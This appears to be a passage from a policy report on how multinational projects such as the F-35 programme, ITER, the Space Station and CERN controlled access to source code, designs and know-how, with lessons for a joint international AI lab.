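Britain's money let its officials help to choose the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, and to decide which features were worth their cost. Level III partners had a seat on the executive committee but no direct vote on what the aircraft should be able to do.

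GAO found that partner staff had equal access to most of the programme's unclassified database, however much their country had paid. Some entries were open only to Americans. Partners' aircraft would also differ from American ones in ways that the programme kept secret. When Flight International asked about the differences for *Meanwhile, Lockheed Martin and USA face disclosure issue*, Jon Schreiber, who handled the programme's international affairs, replied, "We don't divulge that information."

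The United States could insist on these terms partly because it was paying 86% of the development costs. It also carried most of the financial risk, since the partners did not have to share the increase when the estimated development cost rose from $21.2 billion to $33.1 billion. An AI lab with one dominant funder would probably end up with similar terms. In a partnership of mid-sized economies, like the one Abecassis and colleagues propose, no member would have as much bargaining power.

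The schedule also put pressure on American secrecy rules, as had happened in the Manhattan Project. Lockheed Martin expected to need more than 1,000 export authorisations during development, and GAO warned that the rush could lead to inadequate reviews. Some defence officials confirmed that the programme's goals had influenced decisions about which technology to release. To save time, the State Department let American companies share certain unclassified data with more than 200 partner suppliers under a single authorisation. The authorisation excluded sensitive data on stealth, radar and propulsion.

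### Britain asks for the code

Source code is the text that programmers write. Another program turns it into the ones and zeros that the aircraft's processors run, as StrategyPage's *F-35 Tries To Keep Its Secrets* (2009) explains. A state that has only the converted version can use the software but will struggle to change it or check it for hidden functions. The F-35's source code ran to about 8 million lines, according to The Aviationist (2009). An analyst quoted in Teal Group's *U.S. to Withhold F-35 Fighter Software Code* said it controlled "everything from weapons integration to radar to flight dynamics".

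In March 2006 Britain's minister for defence procurement, Paul Drayson, went to Washington and threatened to cancel a $21 billion order for 150 aircraft unless Britain got full access to the source code. The Washington Times (2006) reported that the aircraft could otherwise be "switched off" without warning. FlightGlobal's *Australia and UK deliver technology transfer ultimatum* reported that Australian officials joined Drayson in telling Congress they would not sign up for the next phase without the technology to operate and maintain their aircraft.

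President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair intervened that May, announcing that Britain would be able to "operate, upgrade, employ and maintain" the aircraft and would keep "operational sovereignty" over it, as FlightGlobal reported. The two governments reportedly reached a more detailed agreement in August. The British parliament's defence committee still wanted to cancel the order unless the Americans released enough information for Britain to operate the aircraft independently (Beard, 2006, *Britain threatens to pull out of defense deal*). Drayson signed the agreement for the production phase on 12 December.

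The dispute returned in 2009. In February the head of the programme, Major General Charles Davis, said that no foreign customer could alter the electronic-warfare software (Deep Blue Horizon's *JSF Secrets to Stay Secret* (2009)). In November Schreiber told Reuters that no partner would get the source code: "That includes everybody" (Defense Industry Daily's *F-35 JSF Program* (2009)). Instead, the United States would set up a facility to reprogram the software and distribute upgrades to everyone flying the aircraft.

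*US Export Controls and Technology Transfer Requirements* (Moore, Young and colleagues, 2010) treats this as the United States reopening a settled dispute. It warns that other allies would wonder what to expect if Washington treated its closest partner this way. But Bush and Blair had publicly promised only that Britain would be able to do certain things with the aircraft, and had not mentioned the code. Britain's defence ministry said it had the data it needed at that stage and was confident of getting the rest later.

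Britain also could not easily leave the F-35 programme. It had committed about $2 billion, was building aircraft carriers to fly the F-35 from, and was waiting for the US Senate to approve a treaty easing export controls on many other defence goods. A congressional source quoted in *US Guards JSF Crown Jewels* (2009) said that dropping the F-35 over the code after getting the treaty would look like risking the whole relationship. If a member of a multinational AI lab wants access to the weights or training code, it should therefore get a specific written promise before committing money.

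Washington did not have unrestricted use of all the software either. In 2019 the Pentagon was in dispute with Lockheed Martin over the rights to nine algorithms it needed for a simulator (Host 2019). If a company builds a joint lab's models, the host state could be in the same position.

### Mission data and Israel's exception

Partners have some control over their mission data, the files that describe what an F-35 is likely to encounter. A file might include the signals of a particular air-defence radar, so that the aircraft can recognise the radar and warn the pilot. The source code determines how the aircraft compares the signals it detects with those in the file. Partners can add to the data without seeing this code, much as a user can add words to a spellchecker's dictionary without seeing the program. An F-35 with old mission data can still fly, but it may miss or misidentify a new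 threat.

Partners prepare these files at laboratories on Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Australia, Britain and Canada share one, and Norway and Italy share another. Their own staff work there, using software that the United States controls. Each partner can adapt the aircraft to its own needs without learning how the code works. A joint AI lab could similarly let members add their own documents or training examples to a model whose weights they never receive. The host might learn a lot from those additions, just as a state's mission data could show which enemies it expects to fight.

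The aircraft's logistics system raised a similar worry, because it sent information about partners' fleets back to the United States. Two partners threatened to quit the programme over this, according to US Defense Department documents described in *Two F-35 partners threatened to quit the program. Here’s why they didn’t* (Insinna, 2019). Lockheed Martin then developed a way for states to filter what they sent. If one member hosts a shared AI model, the others will need similar protection for the questions they send it, which could reveal what each government is working on.

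Israel got a better deal than the full partners in some respects. It had paid about a fortieth as much as Britain and had no staff in the programme office. Like Britain, it had threatened not to buy the aircraft without the source code. It eventually won permission to fit its own electronic-warfare equipment, weapons and communications software to its version, the F-35I. Israel is not known to have received the source code, and public accounts describe its software as running alongside the American code. Its experience in electronic warfare and its close ties to Washington probably counted for more than its payment.

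### Theft through contractors

While the United States was refusing to give its partners the code, hackers were stealing other data about the aircraft. In April 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that intruders had copied several terabytes of information about the F-35's design and electronics. They reportedly got in through the networks of two or three contractors, starting in 2007 or earlier. Former American officials said the attacks appeared to come from China, which denied involvement. The intruders encrypted the data as they copied it, so investigators could not tell exactly what they had taken.

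The intruders apparently did not reach the most sensitive material, which the programme kept on computers with no internet connection. Lockheed Martin said it knew of no loss of classified information. This is some evidence that isolating the core of a project works, even when its suppliers are insecure. But an AI lab that let contractors handle its weights would still be at risk, because thieves who can copy several terabytes can copy a large model.

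Sharing the source code with eight governments would have given spies more places to look. But the United States also had many weak points, with 1,650 F-35 suppliers in 47 states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Lightning II* (2024). In September 2026 the Pentagon was also investigating how someone had diverted a shipment of F-35 parts, which were reportedly in China's possession (CBS News' *Pentagon probing how shipment of F-35 fighter jet parts was diverted*).

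### Turkey's removal

In July 2019 the United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme because it had bought the S-400, a Russian air-defence system. American officials feared that if Turkey operated both, the S-400's radar could collect data on how to detect the F-35, and that Russia might obtain that data. They said the other partners agreed with the decision.

Removing Turkey from the F-35 program was difficult. Turkish companies made more than 900 parts for the aircraft, and the Pentagon expected to spend at least $500 million to replace them. Some kept delivering parts well after the expulsion because they still had contracts. Turkey had also been due to build and overhaul engines. Norway and the Netherlands took on engine maintenance, but the Dutch test facility opened only in 2021 and the Norwegian one began work in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service.

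Nobody could take back what Turkish engineers and officials had already learned. Turkey's representative in the programme office had worked on the team for command, communications and intelligence systems and could read most of the unclassified database. There is no public evidence that Turkey passed F-35 secrets to Russia, but the other partners have to rely on Turkey not to do so.

The expulsion still hurt Turkey because the United States held what Turkey wanted most, the aircraft. Turkey's first F-35s were on American soil, where its pilots were training, and the jets never left. *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) Program* (Congressional Research Service, 2020) records that Congress later restricted spending on delivering any F-35s to Turkey. Six years after the expulsion, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan was still asking for Turkey to be let back in. An AI lab would have much less leverage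 over an expelled member that already held a copy of the weights, because the lab could withhold only future models.

The United States has also used the aircraft to influence what customers buy from its rivals. In 2021 the Biden administration paused a sale to the United Arab Emirates because of concerns about Huawei, and the Emirates later suspended the talks.

### The "kill switch" debate

In March 2025, the United States temporarily stopped giving Ukraine military aid and intelligence. This revived an old fear that Washington could switch off its allies' aircraft, and European politicians asked whether their F-35s were at risk. The programme office replied that there was no kill switch. Belgium's defence chief, General Frederik Vansina, said the F-35 was not a remote-controlled aircraft, and the Swiss defence ministry also denied that anyone could disable it remotely.

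No public evidence contradicts the denials. However, the F-35 Joint Program Office describes itself as the US government's representative in the partners' agreement, so its denial was not independent. Partners without the source code also cannot check the software thoroughly themselves.

Washington could stop supplying spare parts, software upgrades and support for mission data, so it would not need a kill switch. The aircraft would probably keep flying for a while but become less useful each month. Marinero's *The F-35's Software Dependencies* made this argument in October 2026, after Ukrainian forces reported a new speed limit on their Starshield satellite terminals. The limit disrupted fast drones. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX developed the system, said that the US military and ultimately the president decided such limits. Reports differed on who had ordered this one.

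A Dutch defence minister, Gijs Tuinman, was more relaxed, suggesting in February 2026 that users could "jailbreak" an F-35 like an iPhone to get around the manufacturer's software restrictions. He gave no details, and changing a combat aircraft's software without its source code would be difficult and dangerous. It would also not secure the supply of spare parts.

Buyers have reacted differently. Canada ordered a review of its planned purchase of 88 aircraft in March 2025, and Spain ruled out the F-35 that August. But Britain, Belgium and Denmark announced plans that year to buy more. Lockheed Martin delivered a record 191 aircraft in 2025, according to 19FortyFive, but customers had ordered them earlier, so the figure is weak evidence of the debate's effect. By late August 2026 it had delivered more than 1,355 in all (Lockheed Martin's *F-35 Lightning II Fast Facts* (2026)).

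### Using what they cannot inspect

Most partners have accepted that the United States will keep the core of the aircraft closed to full inspection. They had few alternatives, since no other Western country sold a comparable stealth fighter. They also had some reassurance: the United States planned to fly about 2,450 F-35s itself, so a serious flaw in the shared software would endanger American pilots too. This is weaker protection against deliberate tampering, because partners' aircraft are not identical to American ones.

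Members of a joint AI lab might accept a similar bargain, for instance if one state ran security for an allied project. They could ask the host to use exactly the same model it gives them, so that any flaw would affect the host too. They could also ask to examine the code and weights under supervision instead of receiving a copy, as some governments do with commercial software.

Without such terms, members would have to trust the host more than F-35 partners trust the United States. A partner that loses American support still has aircraft on its own runways and some time to find a substitute. But a host that runs the only copy of a model on its own computers can cut a member off within seconds.

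## ITER, the International Space Station and CERN: export rules in joint science

Civilian science projects work under export rules similar to those for the F-35, and even a conversation between two colleagues in the same room may count as an export. Three large joint projects have handled these rules differently. The partners in the International Space Station share mainly what they need to connect their parts. Members of ITER, a fusion energy project, license technology to one another. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, publishes its results.

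### When showing a colleague counts as an export

Under American law, someone who releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's country. This is usually called a deemed export. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants the licences, and its *Deemed Exports* lists universities, biochemical firms and computer companies among their typical users. Letting a colleague read a blueprint or explaining a process aloud counts as a release. An engineer in California may therefore need a licence before showing controlled code to a French colleague at the next desk.

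American citizens, permanent residents and some protected people, such as refugees, are exempt. For someone with ties to two foreign countries, officials normally go by the most recent citizenship or permanent residence, according to BIS's *Deemed exports*. The rules also apply abroad, where a firm that receives controlled American technology may need an American licence to show it to an employee from a third country. A joint lab in Europe that used controlled American training code could need such a licence to show it to an Indian researcher, even if every European member had approved her.

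In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the largest closed AI models to any country. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the rule exempted some releases to foreign staff. In May 2025 the department said it would not enforce the rule. Its June 2026 directive to Anthropic was stricter about staff. Anthropic needed a licence before transferring its Mythos or Fable models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Under a similar order, a joint lab in the United States could not let most of its researchers use the model they were building until the department granted a licence.

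Export rules could affect testers even if the model itself is not controlled. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* points out that testing whether a model can help with biological weapons or hacking could release controlled information to the tester. In a joint lab, members would particularly want their own experts to run such tests.

According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the American rules do not cover published information or the results of fundamental research, which broadly means research that scientists are free to publish. An open-science lab like the European Future AI Initiative can therefore avoid much of the paperwork that a secret lab must complete.

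### What a technology control plan contains

Organisations that employ foreigners near controlled technology often write a technology control plan, which sets out who may see which items, rooms and data. American defence contractors need one when they hire a foreign national or host a long-term foreign visitor, according to the U.S. Army's *Technology Control Plan*. In a case closer to AI, the University of Oregon may require a plan when a foreign national gets access to its high-performance computers, according to its *Technology Control Plans*. Everyone on the project has to review and sign the plan.

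Tennessee Tech's *Export Control Technology Control Plan Template* is a six-page form on which a project's leader describes each safeguard, including those for conversations, marking and storage. Ohio University's similar page, *Technology Control Plan (TCP)*, adds badges, entry logs and "time blocking", which restricts work to hours when unauthorised people cannot watch. Company plans also commonly include escorts.

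Suppose that four researchers at a joint lab are developing a controlled recipe for training data. A fifth researcher, from a member state without permission to see it, works in the same building. Their plan might look like this:

| Part of the plan | General rule | What the lab would do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Items | List everything controlled | List the recipe, the code that applies it and the results of failed versions |
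| People | Name everyone who may see the items | Name the four researchers, with their nationalities and any licences |
| Conversations | Discuss the work only where no unauthorised person is present | Use a closed meeting room, never the canteen |
| Marking | Label controlled information | Put a notice on every file and printout |
| Storage | Lock up papers, notebooks and data | Keep the files in an encrypted folder that only four accounts can open |
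| Rooms and hours | Require badges, log entries and set secure times | Record who enters the room and when |
| Escorts | Accompany visitors | Clear the screens before the fifth researcher comes in, and stay with her |

A plan like this mostly prevents mistakes. Honest staff know what they may discuss, and the log gives investigators a starting point if something leaks. It does little to stop one of the four named researchers from leaking deliberately, since conversations outside work aren't logged. It would also be harder to follow in an AI lab than in a workshop with a locked cabinet, because an engineer repairing a crashed training run may need to open the data, the code and the records of earlier runs within the same hour.

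A state can also insist on guarding its own technology abroad. In an agreement on space launches published by the UK Government (2020), Britain agreed to let people authorised by the United States continuously monitor and control access to American launch vehicles and technical data on British soil. A member that supplied secret hardware to a joint AI lab could ask for the same. The host state would then have foreign guards inside a data centre on its territory, and the other members would need assurance that the guards were not tampering with the machines.

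### The Space Station: sharing how the parts connect

The Space Station combines hardware from the United States, Russia, Europe, Japan and Canada. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), the project involved 16 nations, and members of the US Congress worried early on about what American technology the other partners would receive. The partners had set rules for exchanging data and goods in Article 19 of their 1998 intergovernmental agreement, which the Japanese space agency, JAXA, reproduces in *Article 19 Exchange of Data and Goods*.

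The article first requires each partner to transfer the technical data and goods that both sides consider necessary for the other to do its part, though no partner has to break its own export laws. Partners normally exchange data on interfaces, integration and safety without restrictions. If they need detailed design or manufacturing data or the related software for those purposes, the supplier has to provide it but may mark it as protected. Partners share classified data only if both sides agree, and the supplier's government can require a separate security agreement first.

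A mark on the data can limit its use to the recipient's work on the Station and forbid passing it to anyone else without the supplier's written permission. The recipient has to bind its contractors to the same terms, and a state that leaves the project must keep protecting the data it received. Data sent to the European Space Agency counts as sent to all the European partner states unless the sender specifies otherwise. If a bloc of states joined an AI lab as one member, the other members would want to settle in advance whether data sent to the bloc counts as sent to every state in it.

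This lets engineers work from interface documents, which describe how a module attaches to the Station, what electrical power it receives and how its computers exchange data with the rest. American engineers can connect a Japanese laboratory without learning how Japanese companies made its components.

Safety data gets special treatment because everyone aboard the station breathes the same air, so a partner cannot hide a fire risk in its module to protect a trade secret. A joint AI lab could borrow this rule by requiring members to report any sign that a model behaves dangerously, even if they keep the training method to themselves. Sometimes, though, only someone who knows the method can understand the danger. Article 19 handles the equivalent problem by having the supplier mark the details and hand them over. Like NATO's originator control, this works only if the recipient obeys the marking.

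China has never been a partner in the Station, and in 2011 Congress barred NASA, the American space agency, from spending money on bilateral work with China or Chinese-owned companies without specific approval. Congress has kept renewing this law, usually called the Wolf Amendment after congressman Frank Wolf. Later versions let NASA go ahead if it certifies that the work poses no risk of giving China technology that matters for security or the economy.

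In 2013 NASA misread the law and turned away Chinese scientists from a conference on distant planets. It reversed the decision after Wolf explained that the restriction covered dealings with the Chinese government and Chinese-owned companies, not individuals attending an international meeting. China later built its own space station. The law cannot have caused that decision, because China had been planning a station since the 1990s, but it probably left NASA knowing less about the Chinese programme. A joint lab that included the United States and China would need Congress not to pass a similar law for AI.

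### ITER: sharing under licence

The United States and China work together on ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. The other members are India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and Euratom, the European Union's atomic energy community. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006) includes the treaty that governs the project.

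ITER's members contribute mostly in kind, by supplying finished parts and seconding staff, but they also pay some cash. Each has a "domestic agency" that orders parts from its own companies. This spreads the industrial work among the members and lets a company deliver a magnet without sharing its manufacturing methods. The arrangement also has drawbacks. In 2022 ITER found that sections of the reactor vessel did not match their specifications closely enough to weld together, and the repairs added to the project's long delays.

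An annex on information and intellectual property sets out what members must share. The rules differ for technology that they create for ITER and technology that they already had:

- For new technology, the member that created it must give the others a permanent, free licence for publicly funded fusion research. It must also offer them a commercial licence for fusion, on terms at least as good as other customers get.
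- For existing technology built into a part, the owner keeps its rights. If ITER needs the technology to build, run or repair the machine, the other members get a free licence for publicly funded fusion research.
- For existing trade secrets and know-how built into a part, only the ITER organisation gets a free licence, limited to building, operating, maintaining and repairing the machine. The supplier must mark the information as confidential, and ITER pays for any damage if it misuses it. Other members can ask to buy a licence for their public research, but the supplier may offer to sell them the finished part instead.

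Selling the part lets a state cooperate without teaching its competitors how to make it. The other members can use the part in their own research but still depend on the supplier for the next one.

Article 20 of the ITER agreement limits members to peaceful uses and bars them from passing on ITER's material, equipment or technology for nuclear weapons or any other military purpose. This matters because fusion reactors use tritium, a form of hydrogen also used in nuclear weapons. Under the same article, nothing in the agreement requires a member to transfer anything against its own export laws. A government can therefore withhold something it had agreed to share by tightening those laws. The other members could ask for consultation and mediation, but arbitration would need that government's consent.

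No major supplier has left ITER. Members other than the European host could withdraw once the agreement had been in force for ten years, but they would still owe their share of the construction costs, and the licences would continue. The agreement has no procedure for expelling a member. Supplying parts in kind protects a member's methods, but it also makes that member hard to remove. Russia was still taking part in September 2026 despite European sanctions over its invasion of Ukraine, and Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reported that the project relied on Russian expertise and technology.

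### CERN: publishing the results

CERN was founded after the Second World War to do basic research. Article II of CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) bars it from "work for military requirements" and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. The duty to publish covers only CERN's own results. Under Article III, a member state may withhold any information if it thinks disclosure would harm its security.

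The ban on military work makes it easier for governments to accept publication. But a promise to work peacefully does not guarantee that the research will have no military use. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025) notes that the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) at Dubna, near Moscow, makes a similar promise. Borys Grynyov, Ukraine's delegate to CERN's governing council, says that some of JINR's research has military uses.

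Despite its openness, CERN suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, two weeks after the invasion of Ukraine. Russia had never been a full member, but its institutes had worked with CERN for decades. In December 2023 the CERN Council decided to end cooperation with Belarus on 27 June 2024 and with Russia on 30 November 2024.

About 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia, including several hundred from Dubna, worked with CERN before the invasion of Ukraine, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). Dawn's *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties* (2024) reported that in September 2024 CERN expected its break with Russia to affect some 500 people linked to Russian institutes. By the day before the break took effect, fewer than 350 were left, most of whom did not live in Geneva, according to blue News' *Cern ends collaboration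 with institutes from Russia and Belarus* (2024).

CERN continued to work with Russian and Belarusian citizens employed by institutes in other countries, and about 90 scientists found new posts in Europe or the United States that let them stay. Some had signed statements against the Russian government and could not safely go home. About 100 doctoral students who had to leave kept access to CERN's data for a year to finish their theses.

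The largest exception was the institute at Dubna, which counts as an international organisation. Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024) reported that 13 of CERN's 23 member states voted in June 2024 to end the agreement with it, short of the two-thirds majority needed. Many of the others abstained. Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia* reported that only Hungary clearly opposed the exclusion. Dubna scientists who already worked with CERN could continue, but CERN would issue no new passes and start no new joint projects. Critics told Physics Today that the institute was international mainly in name, since 93% of its employees and nearly 80% of its budget came from Russia.

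CERN broke with Russia over the war, not a spying case, so the break is weak evidence of how well openness protects a lab. Grynyov did warn that the link with Dubna gave Russian spies a way to reach the latest science. CERN replied that it was peaceful and transparent, which is a good answer about its results but a weaker one about the skills people gain there. Mikhail Kovalchuk, who heads the Kurchatov Institute, a large Russian state research centre, called the returning specialists "a gift". He had lobbied for the break and wanted it to look like a success, but people who have run CERN's detectors know things that its papers leave out.

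CERN based its exclusion on a scientist's employer, while American deemed-export rules go mainly by citizenship. A Russian physicist could stay at CERN by moving to a German university, but the American rules would still treat him as Russian until he acquired another citizenship or permanent residence. CERN's approach is fairer to individuals but easier for an intelligence service to evade, because a spy can also change employers.

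### Dividing the work of training a model

The three arrangements suit different kinds of secrets. Publication works when members would lose little by sharing the results with everyone, so a joint lab could publish some of its safety research but not a model that could help someone build a weapon. Licences work when others can detect misuse. For example, a company may notice if a rival sells a fusion component based on its patent. Licences suit a training recipe less well, because a state could use the joint lab's recipe for a secret model of its own without outsiders finding out.

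Sharing only interfaces gives more protection because the other members never receive the secret. It requires parts that do their job, and that others can test, without anyone opening them up. Some of the work in building an AI model fits this description better than the rest:

| Part of the work | What members would exchange | What the supplier could keep secret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips and power equipment | Specifications and performance | Design and manufacturing methods |
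| Safety tests | Questions, the model's answers and a score | How the tester chose the questions and judged the answers |
| Graders, programs that score a model's attempts during training | An attempt and a score | The grader's code |
| Training data | Files in an agreed format | How the supplier collected and filtered the data |
| Training code and model design | Most of the code itself | Very little |
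| Final weights | The whole file, or only the model's answers | Everything, if members receive only answers |

Some information leaks even in the easier cases. Whoever runs the model sees the testers' questions, and with enough attempts could work out what a secret grader rewards. A supplier of training data has to let the lab read the data, even if the supplier never explains where the data came from.

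Training code is harder to divide because a fault in one part can show up in another. If a Space Station module draws too much power, engineers can measure the current where it connects. But a model that suddenly gets worse during training could have bad data, a bug in the code, an unsuitable setting or a faulty chip, and one person may need to check all of them to find the cause. Members could hide some tools behind interfaces, but the core team would still need to see most of the method. If the members did not trust a shared core team, they would probably have to accept slower work and more failed runs.

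Final weights cannot be divided by contributor. Training blends everything into the same numbers, so nobody could later remove the part that came from Japan's data or France's code. A member that receives the weights therefore receives what every other member put into them. A partial substitute, based on ITER's rule for trade secrets, would be for the lab to keep the weights and supply members with the model's answers. Members would then depend on the lab for every answer, much as an ITER member that buys a component depends on the maker for the next one.

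## Know-how that leaves with staff: Britain's bomb and Pakistan's centrifuges

Even if a lab keeps its weights and gives members only the model's answers, its secondees will go home knowing how to train a model. Britain and Pakistan both built nuclear programmes partly on what people had learned in a project shared with other countries. British scientists came home from Los Alamos with very little on paper, while A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, left the Netherlands with blueprints and a long list of suppliers.

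### Why a written recipe is often not enough

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) followed seven British laboratories trying to copy a gas laser invented at a Canadian defence laboratory. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version once could build another in a few days. Yet Collins found nobody who had built the laser from written sources alone, even with internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories learned through visits, telephone calls and staff moves.

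The laser's builders struggled partly because they did not know which details mattered. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes and got the impression that it had to machine them very precisely, which it could not do. Another built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly from templates, and an American laboratory built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

Scientists also withheld information politely, answering visitors' questions but volunteering nothing, so visitors learned only what they knew to ask about. Staff at a joint AI lab could do the same to their partners without breaking any rule on sharing.

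MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi make the classic argument about tacit knowledge in weapons work in a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). They interviewed nearly 50 current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. Designers insisted that even the best computer simulations did not replace judgement, which people gained by working beside experienced colleagues and seeing tests. Many had a motive for saying so, because they opposed a ban on testing, but the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgement either. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, says that it takes roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a weapons designer, and that the United States had only about 50 such designers at the height of the Cold War.

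### Britain rebuilds the bomb from memory

After the McMahon Act cut off American information, a British cabinet committee decided in January 1947 to build a bomb alone. By Los Alamos National Laboratory's count, 19 members of the British mission had worked there during the war. Under their agreement with the Americans, they had left the written records behind, so some of them helped compile a "working manual" from memory. Klaus Fuchs was especially useful because his spying had given him an outstanding memory of the work and, unlike his colleagues, he had taken papers out.

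The British planned to copy the American plutonium bomb. According to MacKenzie, they could list its components and explain how it worked, but they knew much less about making it. Nobody on the team knew how to make a crucible that would hold molten plutonium without reacting with it. High-explosive castings shrank unevenly, and the team filled the gaps with adhesive tape. In 1950 the project's leader, William Penney, changed the design because the British worried that assembling the original in flight would be unsafe.

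Under an early plan, the whole atomic research establishment would have had fewer than 400 staff. By the start of 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000 people, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on the weapon. Britain tested its bomb that October, more than five years after deciding to build it, which was longer than the wartime project had taken to make the first one.

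The Soviet Union took about four years to build a bomb after receiving Fuchs's drawings and description, although nobody on its team had worked on the Manhattan Project. This does not show that documents matter more than people, because Stalin gave his bomb enormous priority, whereas Penney's team struggled to get other parts of the British state to release skilled staff. Both countries also had to produce plutonium, and MacKenzie concedes that nobody can tell how long the design work alone would have taken. The evidence supports roughly what Dennis concludes, that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a weapons programme but does not stop it.

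The gaps in the British manual are more useful to a joint lab than the dates. People brought home knowledge of what they had worked on, and even a group spread across many of Los Alamos's divisions had missed important parts. A member state with two secondees in an AI lab would therefore probably learn far less than one with 30.

### Khan at the Dutch subcontractor

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up Urenco to enrich uranium with gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate the type of uranium used in reactors and bombs. In May 1972 Khan joined FDO, a laboratory that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. The Dutch authorities barely checked him. According to Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club*, he claimed on a questionnaire that he would soon become a Dutch citizen and that his South African wife was Dutch.

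Within a week Khan was visiting the enrichment plant at Almelo. Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005) records that his employers let him go many times without official clearance. Security there was relaxed. The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how* describes a snack shop inside the centrifuge building and workers without full clearance passing through.

In late 1974 Khan spent 16 days translating secret German centrifuge papers into Dutch. *Part 1* (2021), a summary of a British government file on the case, attributes this to a misunderstanding about his clearance, which did not cover secret Urenco papers. FDO also let him take documents home to translate, and his wife helped.

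Urenco's rules should have prevented this by requiring a joint commission of the three countries to approve any citizen of another country who worked on the project. A Dutch security officer never told the commission about Khan, and was later forced to retire over it. Britain and West Germany did not run that officer's office, but its one omission kept them from using their veto.

Khan may not have arrived as a spy. The British file contains no sign that he did, and he offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister only in September 1974, four months after India's first nuclear test. If so, even a thorough check in 1972 could not have found any intention to spy. But Laufer reports that Dutch intelligence began watching him soon after he started, because he kept asking about technical matters outside his work. If that is right, it is hard to excuse giving him the German papers two years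 later.

### The photographer's warnings

Khan asked Frits Veerman, FDO's technical photographer, to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home in mid-1975. *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (BZK, 2021), a Dutch interior ministry review, accepts that Veerman twice telephoned FDO's parent company anonymously that year. He told a director's secretary that he suspected a foreign colleague, though the ministry could not establish whether he named Khan. He saw no sign that anyone acted on his calls.

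FDO moved Khan off enrichment work in October 1975, after Dutch officials grew worried about him. He left for Pakistan on 15 December. Veerman did not give the parent company's directors a detailed account until September 1976, with an officer of the Dutch security service present.

In 1977 Khan wrote to Veerman from Pakistan asking for photographs of secret material. Veerman showed the letter to FDO's management, who, by his account, told him it would be better to burn it. That October FDO applied for permission to dismiss him, citing a shortage of work, and he lost his job in July 1978. The Dutch ombudsman found in 1986 that the dismissal was not directly linked to what Veerman had told the security service, but the national whistleblowers' authority later concluded that it probably was connected to his reports.

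The Dutch were slow to tell their partners too. In January 1980 the MP Tam Dalyell asked why the Dutch had waited four years to inform Britain. The Prime Minister replied that she had a copy of the Dutch inquiry's report in confidence and could not discuss its findings, as Hansard (1980) records. According to Kernenergie in Nederland, a Dutch site on the history of nuclear power, the Netherlands published a heavily censored version. In it, the investigators said they could not prove beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken secret data or passed it on.

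### Blueprints, suppliers and Pakistan's decade of work

Khan left with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers, according to Laufer. Outsiders still disagree about which designs reached Pakistan. Laufer traces Pakistan's first working centrifuge, the P-1, to a German machine called the G-1, while Arms Control Wonk (2006) traces it to a different Urenco design, the CNOR. Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch campaign group, cites experts who saw a resemblance between the P-1 and parts of the later 4-M, which Khan had also been able to see. An AI lab that kept no record of who opened which files would have the same trouble working out what it had lost.

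The suppliers may have mattered as much as the drawings. A company that already makes a part has the machines and practised staff that a blueprint can't provide. Pakistan bought electronics to control centrifuge motors and ordered 6,200 steel tubes, and Khan visited the factory that made the tubes. An AI lab's contractors, such as the firms that prepare training data or tune its computing clusters, could give a departing employee's government a similar shortcut.

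Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978, less than two and a half years after Khan left the Netherlands, but it did not have enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon until the mid-1980s. By about 1985 it had abandoned the CNOR centrifuge for another Urenco design, according to Arms Control Wonk. American officials said that China had supplied a proven bomb design, yet Pakistan took several years to master the implosion system.

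| Programme | What it had on paper | Who had relevant experience | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soviet bomb | Fuchs's drawings and description | Nobody from the Manhattan Project | About four years from the papers to a test |
| British bomb | A manual written from memory and some papers Fuchs had taken | About 20 people from Los Alamos | More than five years from the decision to a test |
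| Pakistani enrichment | Blueprints and nearly 100 supplier contacts | Khan, a metallurgist who had often visited the plant | Under two and a half years to first enrichment, and about ten to enough for a bomb |

Pakistan might have built a centrifuge plant without Khan. An early American study, which the National Security Archive has published, found that even a relatively undeveloped country could build one secretly, but would need outside help to do it quickly. Khan probably saved Pakistan years, though nobody can say how many.

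### How quickly AI methods spread

AI companies can reproduce one another's methods much faster than this. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but disclosed little about how it trained the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed a similar model that November. In January 2025 DeepSeek released another, R1, with a paper describing its method. Within days, researchers in Berkeley reproduced the central effect in a small model for about $30 of computing.

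An AI method is easier to copy than the lasers Collins studied, because it is largely code that a second laboratory can run, whereas the laser builders had to file electrodes. But reproducing a method at small scale does not teach a laboratory to keep a training run stable across thousands of chips, and that skill is harder to put in a paper. The four months between o1 and R1 do not measure how long a rival needs to copy a method from scratch, because DeepSeek may have been working on the idea before o1 appeared, and OpenAI suspected it of distillation.

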